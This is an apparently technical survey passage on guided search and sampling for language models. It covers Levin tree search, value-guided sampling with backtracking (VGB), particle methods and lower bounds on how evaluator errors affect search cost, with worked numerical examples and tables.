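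If a language model's step of probability p has length −log p, step lengths vary widely. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.99 has length 0.01 and a token of probability 0.001 has length 6.9. Because the probabilities of a prefix's continuations at each depth add up to at most 1, at most e^x nodes at that depth can lie within distance x of the prefix. An error of 6.9 therefore lets the search expand at most about 1,000 nodes per level, instead of a number that doubles at every level. The number of levels has no such limit, so a search could follow a predictable passage for thousands of tokens after a wrong step.

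### Levin tree search

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, show that this problem can prevent a search that always expands the most probable node from ever finding a solution. In their example, the root's left child starts an endless chain of nodes, each with probability 1/2, and the solution is below the right child with probability at most 1/4. The search follows the chain forever. In Levin tree search, the ratio of depth to probability keeps rising along the chain, so the search eventually expands the nodes below the right child.

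With this ordering, if a solution has depth d, counting the root as 1, and the guiding policy gives it probability π, the search expands at most c = d/π nodes before it finds a solution. Every node expanded up to that point has a depth of at most c times its probability. The explored tree has at most as many nodes as the sum of its leaves' depths, and this sum is at most c because the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1.

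The guarantee has no term for heuristic error because the search uses no evaluator. It depends instead on the probability of the solution under the policy, and a poor policy can force the search to expand many nodes. For a binary tree with equal probabilities, *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound of 2^d·d/(d + 1) − 1 expansions, which is about 1 million at d = 20. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) refines the ratio by replacing depth with another measure, and proves that more than (θ − 1)/B nodes have a ratio of at most θ, where B is the average number of children.

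Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a neural network as the policy. A single sampled attempt per level solved 669 levels, and up to 200 attempts per level solved 881. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with 6.6 million expansions, but two levels took more than half of them. The network had learned only from easier levels and presumably gave the solutions to these two very low probabilities. Mixing 1 per cent random choice into the policy reduced the total to 5.0 million expansions. It also keeps the policy from giving a necessary step zero probability, which would prevent the search from ever finding the solution.

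*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* extends the method by multiplying the ratio by a factor computed from a heuristic. A good evaluator can then compensate for a policy that assigns too low a probability to the right path.

### What the bound says about a base model

If the base model gives every correct step a probability of q, the bound is T/q^T, which is exponential in T for any fixed q below 1. With q = 0.99, the bound is 273 expansions at T = 100 and 23 million at T = 1,000. With q = 0.9, it is 3.8 million at T = 100 and 6 × 10^48 at T = 1,000. For the bound to be polynomial, −log π must grow no faster than a multiple of log T, so the average −log probability per step must shrink at least as fast as (log T)/T, up to a constant factor. In the single-solution tree, the relative error an evaluator can have shrinks at the same rate. For a bound of a million expansions at T =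 1,000, the correct steps need a geometric mean probability of about 0.993.

If there is only one solution, independent sampling needs almost as much computation as Levin tree search, because it takes 1/π attempts of T steps on average. If there are many solutions, sampling can need far less. Orseau and colleagues describe a binary tree with equal probabilities in which half of the nodes at depth d are solutions. Sampling needs two attempts on average, but Levin tree search expands at least 2^d nodes because it considers each solution's probability separately. The number of attempts sampling needs depends on the sum of these probabilities, which is the true value V* at the root. Sampling therefore needs less computation than the bound for Levin tree search when a base model spreads its probability over many wordings of a correct answer.

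*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* applies Levin tree search to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, sampling three candidates for each next step. It compares this method with a depth-first search that, in most tasks, also uses part of the same budget to have the model judge every candidate. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Levin tree search solved 70.4 per cent of a set of logic problems, against 49.0 per cent for depth-first search. On block-stacking problems, as plans lengthened from 2 steps to 12, accuracy fell from 33.3 per cent to 6.5 per cent for Levin tree search and from 20.0 per cent to 0 for depth-first search.

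The guarantee here is weaker than the one for Sokoban, where the program can check whether a level is solved. This search returns the first finished output it reaches without checking it, and the bound limits only the time to reach a finished output among the sampled candidates. The bound still holds if that output is wrong, or if the three-candidate samples never included a correct one.

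## Proofs for guided sampling: how small errors compound and how backtracking contains them

Classical proofs count the nodes a search expands before it reaches a solution. Rohatgi and colleagues study a different task, drawing random outputs from a language model with the right frequencies. They prove that a sampler that only moves forward can turn small evaluator errors into large distortions as outputs get longer. A sampler that sometimes erases its latest step can contain these errors in time that grows as a low power of the output length T, provided that the scores of complete outputs are exact.

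### The distribution to sample from

Every complete output has a nonnegative final score. The target distribution gives each output a probability proportional to its base-model probability times its final score. If correct outputs score 1 and wrong ones 0, the target is the base model's distribution with the wrong outputs removed. A correct proof that is ten times as likely as another correct proof under the base model is still ten times as likely under the target.

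The final score can also be computed from a graded reward r, as exp(r/β). The target is then the distribution that maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Raising β keeps the outputs closer to the base model's but lowers the expected reward. Developers commonly train models on this same objective after pre-training.

With a yes-or-no final score, every output in the target distribution is correct. Anyone who can sample from that distribution can therefore also solve the search problem of finding one correct answer, even if they don't care how often each answer appears.

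### Exact values make every step exact

Step-by-step guided sampling draws each next step in proportion to its base-model probability times the evaluator's score. When the evaluator is V*, a step's probability is its base-model probability times V* of the new prefix, divided by V* of the old one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output cancels every V* in the middle, leaving the output's base-model probability times its final score, divided by V* of the empty prefix. This is exactly the target probability.

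The amount of computation depends on how the program draws each step. If there are only a small number b of possible next steps, the program can score them all, which takes bT evaluations over T steps. If the steps are whole sentences, it draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to its score. The total number of draws is then roughly T times the largest per-step coverage anywhere in the tree.

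Rejection sampling of complete outputs depends instead on whole-output coverage, which is a product of T per-step ratios and can reach 2^T when each ratio is 2. In the three-letter task, where valid outputs contain no c, the base model gives a and b a probability of 1/3 each and the target gives them 1/2 each. Per-step coverage is therefore 1.5, and whole-output coverage is 1.5^T. At T = 100, sampling letter by letter takes about 150 draws, while rejection sampling takes about 4 × 10^17 complete outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for any coverage C up to 2^T, some problems with that coverage require on the order of C evaluations from any method that uses only the final scores.

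### A small bias repeated at every step

To show how errors compound, Rohatgi and colleagues give the three-letter task an evaluator that returns V* for every prefix, except that it multiplies the value by 1 + ε if the latest letter is a. With ε = 0.1 and six letters to go, a valid prefix ending in b correctly scores 0.088, and one ending in a scores 0.097.

The sampler now chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. It never chooses c, so every output is valid, but outputs with many a's are too frequent. The excess of a's grows in proportion to T, while the random variation in their number grows only as √T, so the bias eventually dominates. The table shows the size of the bias as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions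 that share no outputs.

| T | Average number of a's in the target | Average with the flawed evaluator | Standard deviation in the target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The distance in this example is at least of order ε√T until it approaches 1. To keep the distance small as T grows, ε must shrink faster than 1/√T.

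With a larger ε, the sampler produces some valid outputs far too rarely. If ε = 1, it chooses a with probability 2/3. At T = 100, outputs with no more a's than b's make up at least half of the target distribution, and each is at least 360 times less likely under the sampler than under the target. This factor grows exponentially with T, so someone who needs one of these outputs may never see it.

The errors compound because the cancellation described above fails. A sampler has to make the probabilities of the next steps add up to 1, so it divides by the weighted average of their scores. Under V*, this average equals the score of the current prefix. With a flawed evaluator the two can differ, and each step then multiplies the output's probability by a small error factor. If all scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, one step can distort a probability by a factor of up to (1 + ε)². For ε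 = 0.1, the distortion can reach a factor of 1.21 per step and 190 million over 100 steps.

### An evaluator that is one step late

In the other example, each step is 0 or 1, and the base model chooses between them with equal probability. The final score is e raised to the number of 1s, so each step in the target distribution is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent. For each prefix, the evaluator returns the true value of the prefix without its latest step.

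This evaluator gives a prefix the same score whether it is extended by 0 or by 1, so the sampler chooses between them with equal probability, as the base model does without guidance. At T = 100, the sampler's outputs contain 50 ones on average instead of 73.

The evaluator is fairly accurate by log-error, since its scores are never off by more than a factor of 1.86 (a log-error of 0.62), and this bound does not grow with T. Its score for a prefix omits whether the latest step was a 0 or a 1. This information can be recovered from the score of the next prefix, but a sampler that never backtracks cannot use it.

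### Evaluators that are exact for a different final score

An evaluator can be wrong without its errors compounding if it is consistent, meaning that its Bellman error is zero at every prefix. A consistent evaluator is the exact V* for a different final score, the one it assigns to complete outputs. The same cancellation therefore occurs, and the sampler draws exactly from the target distribution for that score.

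If the evaluator is consistent and its scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, the probability of each output is off by a factor of at most (1 + ε)², whatever the horizon. With ε = 0.1, the error is at most a factor of 1.21 for the whole output, rather than for each step. The flawed evaluator in the three-letter task is not consistent, because at a prefix ending in b, the average score of the continuations is 1 + ε/2 times the prefix's own score.

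A developer can guarantee consistency by computing the scores from a second language model. Each step multiplies the prefix's score by the ratio of the second model's probability for that step to the base model's. Guided sampling with these scores reproduces the second model, so its accuracy depends on how close that model is to the target. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains earlier observations that such implicit evaluators guide individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones. Training a network to predict the outcomes of sampled completions does not ensure that its scores are consistent.

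### Value-guided sampling with backtracking

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree of outputs. It differs from step-by-step guided sampling mainly in that it can also erase the latest step. It works as follows:

1. If an exact final score is available, use it for complete outputs instead of the evaluator.
2. Start at the empty prefix.
3. Give every possible move a weight. Appending a step has a weight equal to its base-model probability times the evaluator's score for the longer prefix. Erasing the latest step has a weight equal to the evaluator's score for the current prefix. The empty prefix has nothing to erase, and a complete output cannot grow.
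4. Flip a fair coin. On heads, stay put. On tails, choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times and return the current prefix. If it is not a complete output, run the walk again.

The coin makes the walk pause at random so that its distribution can converge. Every move changes the prefix length by one, so without pauses the walk would alternate between even and odd lengths forever.

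Suppose the current prefix scores 0.30 and has three possible next steps, x, y and z.

| Move | Base-model probability | Score | Weight | Probability if the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append x | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 35.1% |
| Append y | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 10.5% |
| Append z | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.8% |
| Erase the latest step | – | 0.30 (current prefix) | 0.30 | 52.6% |

The continuations score 0.27 on average, slightly less than the current prefix, so the walk is slightly more likely to go back than forward. Under V*, the two scores would be equal and the walk would go back exactly half the time. The lower the continuations score relative to the current prefix, the more often the walk backtracks. The developer does not have to set a threshold or a backtracking quota, which the heuristic of Botta and colleagues requires.

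This rule lets the walk use information that the one-step-late evaluator supplies too late for a forward sampler. In most of the tree, the walk still appends 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the evaluator scores them equally at that point. But after a 0, the continuations score only 0.54 times as much as the current prefix, so the next move erases the 0 with probability 65 per cent. After a 1, the ratio is 1.46 and the probability of erasure is 41 per cent, so 1s survive more often.

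### Why errors at unfinished prefixes cancel

The walk's long-run behaviour follows from a standard fact about random walks on networks. If every connection between two nodes has a weight, and a walker chooses each connection with probability proportional to its weight, then the time the walker spends at each node is, in the long run, proportional to the total weight of that node's connections.

VGB is such a walk. The weight of the connection between a prefix and its extension is the base model's probability of writing the whole extended prefix, times the evaluator's score for it. A complete output connects only to the prefix one step shorter, and that connection's weight is the output's base-model probability times its final score. If the final scores are exact, the walk therefore visits complete outputs in the target proportions. Evaluator errors at shorter prefixes change how much time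 the walk spends at those prefixes and how quickly it moves, but not the proportions among complete outputs.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends this argument to models that fill in the positions of a text in any order. It treats the larger network of partially filled texts as an average of ordinary trees, one for each order. The walk again visits complete outputs with exactly the right frequencies, and bounding the error factor again limits how long the walk takes.

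### The Sinclair–Jerrum walk

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They studied the link between counting a problem's solutions and drawing one at random. In satisfiability, for example, a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes a logical formula true. Anyone who can count these solutions exactly can also draw one at random, by fixing the variables one at a time and choosing each value with probability proportional to the number of solutions it leaves.

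Sampling a solution by fixing one variable at a time is step-by-step guided sampling with a uniform base model and a yes-or-no final score. V* of a partial assignment is the fraction of its completions that are solutions, so an approximate evaluator corresponds to an approximate counter of solutions. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, earlier reductions from sampling to counting amplified the counter's errors. Sinclair and Jerrum avoided this by making the sampler a random walk that could release variables it had already fixed. Their sampler could reach high accuracy even if the counts were wrong by a factor that grew polynomially with the size of the problem.

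### How long the walk takes

The main theorem for VGB assumes that final scores are exact and that every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*. The walk then takes about T²(1 + ε)⁴ moves per run, times logarithmic factors that depend on the desired accuracy. A run ends in a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), and the distribution of these complete outputs is as close to the target as desired.

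The factor T² is expected for a walk that goes forward and back about equally often, since such a walk takes on the order of T² moves to cover a distance of T. The proof makes this precise by looking for bottlenecks. To leave the part of the tree below a given prefix, the walk has to cross the single connection above that prefix. Under V*, each of the at most T levels below the prefix has the same total weight as this connection, so the connection's share of the weight in that part of the tree is at least of order 1/T. Evaluator errors can reduce this share by a factor of (1 + ε)², and the number of moves grows as the inverse square of the share, which gives T²(1 + ε)⁴.

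If the evaluator misjudges every unfinished prefix by up to a factor of 2, the bound on the number of moves rises by a factor of 16. If the errors reach a factor of 10, the bound rises by a factor of 10,000, which is large but does not depend on the horizon. If the errors grow with the horizon T, up to a factor of T^c, the bound grows as T^(2+4c), which is still polynomial for any fixed c.

Only about one run in T ends in a complete output, so the total computation is of order T³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that longer pauses at complete outputs would reduce this to T², which may be the limit for algorithms of this type. Each move also requires scoring every possible next step. If there are too many to score, the program can draw candidates by rejection sampling, with computation per move proportional to per-step coverage.

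The constants in the proof are large. For T = 100, ε = 0.1 and a total variation distance of 0.01, they give about 14 million moves per run and up to 880 runs on average. This is far less than the 4 × 10^17 complete outputs that rejection sampling would need in the three-letter task, but still too much work for any practical system to do for 100 steps. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop each walk at its first complete output, which is much faster but can bias the output frequencies.

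With a perfect evaluator, step-by-step sampling is exact after T steps, so VGB is wasteful. Azarmehr and colleagues study a setting where the evaluator returns the exact expected number of further draws needed to reach a solution under the best possible strategy. They show that the optimal algorithm keeps one prefix and draws next steps from it until one lowers that number, then continues from there. It never has to erase more than the latest step.

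They also prove that this works with a noisy evaluator if the noise is random and independent across calls, because the program can then average repeated scores. If the optimal strategy takes n draws and the noise is a fixed fraction of the quantity being estimated, the total computation is of order n³ log n. However, a trained network usually returns the same score for the same prefix every time, so averaging doesn't reduce its error. A language model acting as a judge may give varying scores, but averaging them removes only the random part of the error.

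### Errors that are small only on average

A learned evaluator is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of V* at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker theorem that requires errors to be small only on average. At each length, the ratio of the evaluator's score to V* must average at most 1 + ε, and so must the inverse ratio. An evaluator that is off by a factor of 1,000 on one prefix in 10,000 and exact on the rest meets this condition with ε = 0.1, whereas the uniform condition would require ε = 999.

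The average is over prefixes of outputs drawn from the target distribution, not from the base model. This condition is hard to check because the program cannot yet sample from the target. Conditions that are easier to check, such as a small average error on the base model's outputs, are not enough.

Under the average condition, the walk needs about T⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ moves, and the program returns the prefix the walk has reached at a randomly chosen moment. The theorem guarantees coverage of the target but not closeness to it. Apart from a fraction δ of the target's probability, the program returns each output with at least its target probability divided by 48T(1 + ε)²/δ. For T = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 58,000. The guarantee is weak, but the factor grows only linearly with T. In both failure examples, step-by-step sampling makes at least a constant fraction of the target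 too rare by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

Given a reliable yes-or-no test, a program can find a correct answer by drawing many outputs from VGB, on the order of the coverage factor, and returning one that passes. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that a particle method can sample approximately from the target under the same average condition, if final scores are exact and per-step coverage is bounded.

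The average condition does not limit the evaluator's errors at dead ends (prefixes with V* = 0), because outputs in the target distribution never pass through them. But an evaluator that gives high scores to a large region of dead ends would draw the walk into that region and keep it there. The proof therefore requires the evaluator to score every dead end 0, which makes it valid to treat the total weight of all prefixes as an average over the target. This requirement holds automatically when the final score is exp(r/β), because that score is never 0 and so there are no dead ends. With a yes-or-no score, it restricts which evaluators the proof covers, as it does in the uniform theorem.

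### What is lost without an exact final check

If the evaluator also scores the complete outputs, the walk still converges, but to a different distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times the evaluator's final score. If these final scores are all within a factor of 1.1 of the true ones, each probability is within a factor of 1.21 of the target. This bound holds for outputs of any length, and running the walk longer does not tighten it.

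This bound often does not apply to tasks with right and wrong answers, because the correct score for a wrong output is zero, and any positive score is off by an infinite factor. If wrong outputs that get full marks far outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of the 20-step path, even a walk that settles perfectly returns mostly wrong outputs. Backtracking corrects inconsistencies between the scores of prefixes and complete outputs, but it reproduces any errors in the scores of complete outputs.

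### When maximising does worse than sampling

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which always keeping the prefixes with the highest values, as beam search does, fails to produce the highest final score even though the evaluator returns V* exactly.

Outputs are strings of T zeros and ones, and the base model flips fair coins. For T = 20, the final scores are:

- 1 if the string starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0;
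- 1/512 if the string starts with 1;
- 0 otherwise.

A string that starts with 0 ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so V* after an initial 0 is 1/1,024. After an initial 1, it is 1/512. A greedy program that always takes the best-scored step starts with 1 and ends with a final score of 1/512. Beam search fails in the same way because, for the first ten steps, every prefix that starts with 1 has twice the value of every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth step, 512 prefixes start with 1, so a beam of width 512 or less keeps none that start with 0. For T = 100, the beam would have to be wider than about 5.6 × 10^14 to keep one.

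Step-by-step guided sampling starts with 0 in one run out of three, since the two values are in the ratio 1 to 2. In those runs, following V* then produces ten zeros at the end and a score of 1. The average score is therefore slightly above 1/3, more than 170 times the score of greedy search and beam search.

The evaluator makes no errors here, but it gives the average score of the base model's completions from each prefix, while a maximising search needs the best score that any completion could reach. An evaluator that returned this maximum would let even a greedy search find a perfect output, but one trained on sampled completions estimates the average. Beam search does better than sampling with the same V* in other problems, so this example does not establish a general ranking of the two methods.

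## Proofs of unavoidable cost, and one scale for the thresholds

The guarantee for VGB shows that it runs in polynomial time if the evaluator is accurate enough, but a cleverer algorithm might need less accuracy. Zhu and Lu, and Azarmehr and colleagues, prove lower bounds that limit how much a cleverer algorithm could help. These bounds hold for every algorithm that learns about outputs only by drawing steps from the base model and reading the evaluator's scores. In both proofs, the good outputs all start with the same prefix, and the evaluator scores that prefix like many others.

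### A hidden prefix

In Zhu and Lu's model, an algorithm can sample a next step from the base model at any prefix and query any prefix's score. It can use the results in any way, but it can return an output only if it has visited every prefix of that output. The distribution of its outputs must be within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target distribution. Final scores are exact, so evaluator errors only increase the running time.

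In an example of the construction with a Bellman error of 100 per cent and T = 30, the base model flips fair coins, and one string of 20 flips is secret. The evaluator gives every prefix of up to 20 steps a score of 1. After that, the score doubles with each step if the output began with the secret string, and halves otherwise. The final score is 1,024 for outputs that begin with the secret string and 1/1,024 for all others.

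There are about a million strings of 20 flips, so the base model rarely writes the secret one. But outputs that begin with the secret string get final scores about a million times higher, so together they have half of the target's probability. A sampler within 1/3 of the target must return one of these outputs at least one time in six. No score helps the sampler find the secret string before it visits that string, so it has to try at least a sixth of the million strings.

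For a Bellman error of ε, Zhu and Lu state the bound as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), up to a constant factor. If the only restriction is that scores change by at most a factor of L per step, the bound is L^(2T/3). They get the first formula by replacing 2 with 1 + ε throughout the construction, including in the number of branches. Because the number of branches must be whole, the proof as written is valid only when 1 + ε is a whole number.

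It can be repaired by keeping two branches and shortening the secret string. For ε = 0.01 and T = 300, let the secret string have 8 steps, and let each of the other 292 steps raise or lower the score by a factor of 1.01. The outputs below the secret string then make up 57 per cent of the target, and a sampler has to try at least 60 of the 256 strings. The original formula gives about 7, so the repaired version is stronger.

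### How many particles are enough

Zhu and Lu also prove an upper bound for sequential Monte Carlo, a standard particle method:

1. Draw N first steps from the base model. Each one starts a particle.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to its score divided by its score one step earlier.
3. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Extend each particle by one step from the base model, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete.
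5. Weight and redraw the complete outputs once more, and return one at random.

With infinitely many particles, this samples exactly from the target. The proof calculates how much a finite number distorts the result. Redrawing the particles causes random errors in their proportions, but these average to zero, so to a first approximation they do not bias the output. The remaining bias is of order 1/N for N particles, and it arises because the program divides by the total weight, which is random.

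Later steps can magnify the bias from a round of redrawing if some prefixes have much higher expected future weights than others. Let q be the largest ratio between the expected future weights of two prefixes. A particle's current weight lies between 1/L and L. A Bellman error of ε means that each later weight has an expected value within a factor of 1 + ε of 1. With k weights still to come, q is therefore at most L²(1 + ε)^(2k). One round of redrawing adds a bias of at most q³/(2N), and summing over all T rounds shows that N = L⁶T(1 + ε)^(6(T−1))/(2δ) particles are enough to get within a distance of δ from the target.

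The table compares the bounds for T = 300, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1 in the last column.

| Bellman error | Lower bound, (1 + ε)^(2T/3) | Factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) in the particle bound | Particles that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 96,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 6 | 580,000 |
| 0.33% (1/T) | 1.9 | 390 | 38 million |
| 1% | 7.3 | 5.7 × 10^7 | 5.4 × 10^12 |
| 5% | 17,000 | 1.0 × 10^38 | 9.9 × 10^42 |

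At 1 per cent error, the lower bound is about 7 and the particle bound contains a factor of nearly 60 million, so these bounds don't show whether such an evaluator is good enough for 300 steps. Both bounds stop being polynomial in T when ε grows faster than (ln T)/T. If ε = c(ln T)/T, the lower bound grows roughly as T^(2c/3) and the factor in the particle bound as T^(6c). Zhu and Lu give the threshold as a constant divided by T, which keeps the exponential factor constant and makes the total computation of order L⁶T²/δ. An error larger by a factor of log T still gives a polynomial bound, though possibly one of high degree.

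Zhu and Lu's theorem about step-by-step guided sampling, which follows a single particle, gives only an upper bound on the error. Each step adds at most 2ε to the total variation distance, so the total over T steps is at most 2Tε. Zhu and Lu conclude that this sampler helps only if ε is below 1/(2T), but that does not follow from the theorem. When ε is larger, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and so gives no information. In the three-letter task, the evaluator that favours the letter a by 10 per cent has a Bellman error of about 5 per cent on valid prefixes, ten times the supposed limit at T = 100. The theorem's bound is then 10, while the actual distance is 0.19.

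For higher precision, Zhu and Lu propose running the step-by-step sampler repeatedly and keeping one output at a time. A new output is more likely to replace the current one if its final score is high relative to how likely the sampler was to produce it. This correction, called a Metropolis–Hastings step, removes the sampler's bias over many rounds. Halving the permitted distance δ doubles the number of particles in the particle bound, but adds only a fixed number of rounds to this method.

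These upper bounds do not cover tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong, because they assume that a score changes by at most a factor of L per step, so it can never fall to 0 and there are no dead ends. It is also unclear how much a good approximation to the target helps in practice. Golowich and colleagues found in experiments that their criteria for particle methods predict the sampling error well, but not necessarily the accuracy of the final answers.

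### Errors in the expected effort

Azarmehr and colleagues measure the distance from a prefix x to a solution as n(x), the expected number of draws that the best possible backtracking strategy still needs. That strategy moves on from a prefix only when a draw lowers n.

This rule sometimes rejects a usable continuation. Suppose the next step from x leads with probability 0.2 to a prefix 10 draws from a solution, with probability 0.3 to one 30 draws away, and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting for the better prefix takes 5 draws on average, and reaching a solution from there takes 10 more, for a total of 15. Accepting either prefix would take 2 draws on average to leave x and then 22 more to reach a solution, for a total of 24. So n(x) = 15, and the program should discard the prefix 30 draws away.

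The proof that this rule is optimal uses the fact that a new draw does not change the prospects of the prefixes already found. If the best plan after a draw is to go back to an older prefix, starting from that prefix before the draw would have been at least as good. The program therefore never needs to keep a large collection of alternatives.

Computing n exactly requires going through the whole tree, so Azarmehr and colleagues ask what happens if the evaluator returns n only to within a fraction ε. They build a tree in which every inner node has Δ neighbours, including its parent, and the base model moves to a random neighbour. The target is a random leaf at depth 10d. Each move towards the target takes Δ draws on average, so n is Δ times the number of edges to it.

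The evaluator scores every node down to depth εd as if it were on the path to the target, so all nodes at the same depth get the same score. Below that depth, it scores the nodes in every wrong subtree as if the subtree had branched off the correct path at depth εd. The scores are exact only inside the correct subtree, so an algorithm can recognise that subtree only after entering it.

With Δ = 4 and ε = 0.2, if the target is at depth 500, the best strategy needs 2,000 draws, and the correct subtree is one of 78,732 at depth 10. If the target is at depth 5,000, the best strategy needs 20,000 draws, but the correct subtree is one of about 7 × 10^47 at depth 100. No score is off by more than 4 per cent, well below the permitted 20 per cent.

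The classical calculations already showed that A* expands exponentially many nodes when the error is proportional. This theorem shows that no algorithm relying on the same scores can avoid exponential growth. Azarmehr and colleagues write the bound as exponential in the optimal number of draws, with a constant that depends strongly on ε. With the tree they choose for ε = 0.1, the bound doubles for every 10,240 draws added to the optimum. It grows much faster with narrower trees.

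When the noise is independent at every call, the polynomial algorithm of Azarmehr and colleagues averages repeated scores to estimate n to within 0.1, and it accepts a new prefix only if the new prefix's estimate is at least 0.5 lower. Ignoring smaller improvements at most doubles the number of draws. The averaging, however, takes many evaluations. With the constants in the proof, each estimate requires about 1.8 million of them for a prefix 40 draws from a solution and noise with an average size of 8.

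Averaging repeated scores of the same prefix does not remove a trained network's errors, because its fixed weights give the same score every time. Related prefixes are also likely to share errors, as in the lower bound, where one misleading pattern covers whole subtrees. Averaging over several networks or differently worded judging prompts would reduce only the part of the error that varies between them.

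### Small errors on average can hide everything

Developers typically train an evaluator to have a small average error on the base model's outputs, and they measure its accuracy the same way. Rohatgi and colleagues show that several natural limits on this kind of average error are not enough for any efficient algorithm to work.

Even a tiny additive error in the value V can force a long search. Suppose the base model flips 40 fair coins and only one string is correct. The evaluator scores every prefix of up to 20 steps 0 and every longer prefix exactly. On the correct path, V* is at most about one in a million through step 20, so no score is off by more than that. But the program has no guidance for the first 20 steps, so it has to try on the order of a million prefixes before it finds a positive score.

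The error in this example is tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the base model's chance of success, about 10^−12. This chance is V* at the root. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an additive error of at most ε times V* at the root is acceptable if the program knows V* at the root. The program adds this maximum error to every score so that no score is too low, and the modified scores then meet the average-error condition for VGB with 2ε in place of ε. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, ε = 0.1 allows an absolute error of at most 10^−7.

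Another candidate is a small ratio of true value to evaluator score, averaged over the base model's outputs. Suppose that only outputs beginning with 20 zeros have a positive final score. One of these, the secret output, scores about 1 and the others about one millionth each, so the secret output makes up half of the target distribution. The evaluator is exact for the first 20 steps and then gives every continuation of the 20 zeros the same score of about one millionth.

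The average ratio differs from 1 by at most about one millionth, because the base model almost never writes 20 zeros. But a guided sampler writes them every time, because the correct scores in the first half lead it to them, and after that the evaluator is useless. No algorithm that relies on these scores can return the secret output more than about once in a million attempts, on average over the possible secrets. An exact final check would help only by letting the algorithm test the million candidates one by one.

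A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the score, under both the base model and the target, is also not enough to make search tractable. In the example, an output from the base model starts with 0 with probability 1/T⁴. An output from the target starts with 0 half the time and then almost always follows a secret string. After a 0, the evaluator gives every prefix the correct score for the secret string's prefix of the same length. That score is right for prefixes that follow the secret string and wrong for the others, but both distributions rarely produce the others.

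For T = 100, the base model starts with 0 once in 100 million outputs, and the target strays from the secret path less than once in a million. The evaluator still contains no information about the secret string. Under any algorithm that relies on it, outputs that make up at least a quarter of the target's probability are too rare by a factor of more than 2^97. The average condition for VGB rules out this evaluator because it averages the ratio V/V* instead of its logarithm, and the ratio is enormous on the neglected prefixes.

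This result assumes that the algorithm cannot see the true final scores. An algorithm that saw them could in principle find the secret string. Rohatgi and colleagues expect that this search would be very long, but they do not prove it.

### One scale for the thresholds

No single source puts all these results on one scale, but we can compare them using their definitions. Let λ be the largest log-error at any unfinished prefix, which is also the largest additive error in −log V*. VGB's bound of T²(1 + ε)⁴ moves then becomes T²·exp(4λ), apart from logarithmic factors. Pearl's formula for A* has the same form, with the typical error in the exponent. In both cases, an error that grows as log T keeps the number of search steps polynomial in T.

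The hidden-prefix example shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can tolerate much more error than this. Outputs that begin with a secret prefix have final score e^λ, and all others have e^−λ. The evaluator scores every unfinished prefix 1, so its log-error never exceeds λ. If there are e^(2λ) equally likely candidates for the secret prefix, the outputs that begin with it make up at least half of the target distribution, and a sampler has to try at least a sixth of the candidates. If λ grows faster than every multiple of log T, the number of candidates it must try grows faster than every polynomial in T.

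The bounds are still far apart. For T = 1,000 and scores off by up to a factor of 1,000, the lower bound is about 170,000 prefixes and the upper bound is on the order of 10^18 moves. The next table shows how different patterns of error affect the factor exp(4λ).

| Largest log-error λ | Factor exp(4λ) at T = 100 | At T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln 2 (scores off by up to a factor of 2) | 16 | 16 |
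| ¼ ln T | 100 | 1,000 |
| ln T | 10^8 | 10^12 |
| 1 per cent per step, accumulated | 54 | 1.9 × 10^17 |
| 10 per cent of the distance, for a solution of probability 2^−T | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^120 |

The effect of per-step errors depends on their sum. If the score drifts away from V* by a factor of 1 + ε at every step, the log-error reaches about Tε, so ε can be at most about (log T)/T, which is the threshold in Zhu and Lu's bounds. Larger errors are tolerable if they cancel. The one-step-late evaluator has a Bellman error of up to 86 per cent at every step, but its log-error never exceeds 0.62, so exp(4λ) is 12 at any horizon.

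The same holds for particle methods. Multiplying a particle's successive weights cancels the intermediate scores and leaves the last score divided by the first. If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, the ratio q in the particle proof is at most L²(1 + ε)⁴, however many steps remain. It is then enough to use L⁶T(1 + ε)¹²/(2δ) particles. For T = 300, L = 2, δ = 0.1 and scores within 10 per cent, this is about 300,000. A bound based on Bellman error alone would have to allow for a 21 per cent mismatch at every step, which would make it many orders of magnitude larger.

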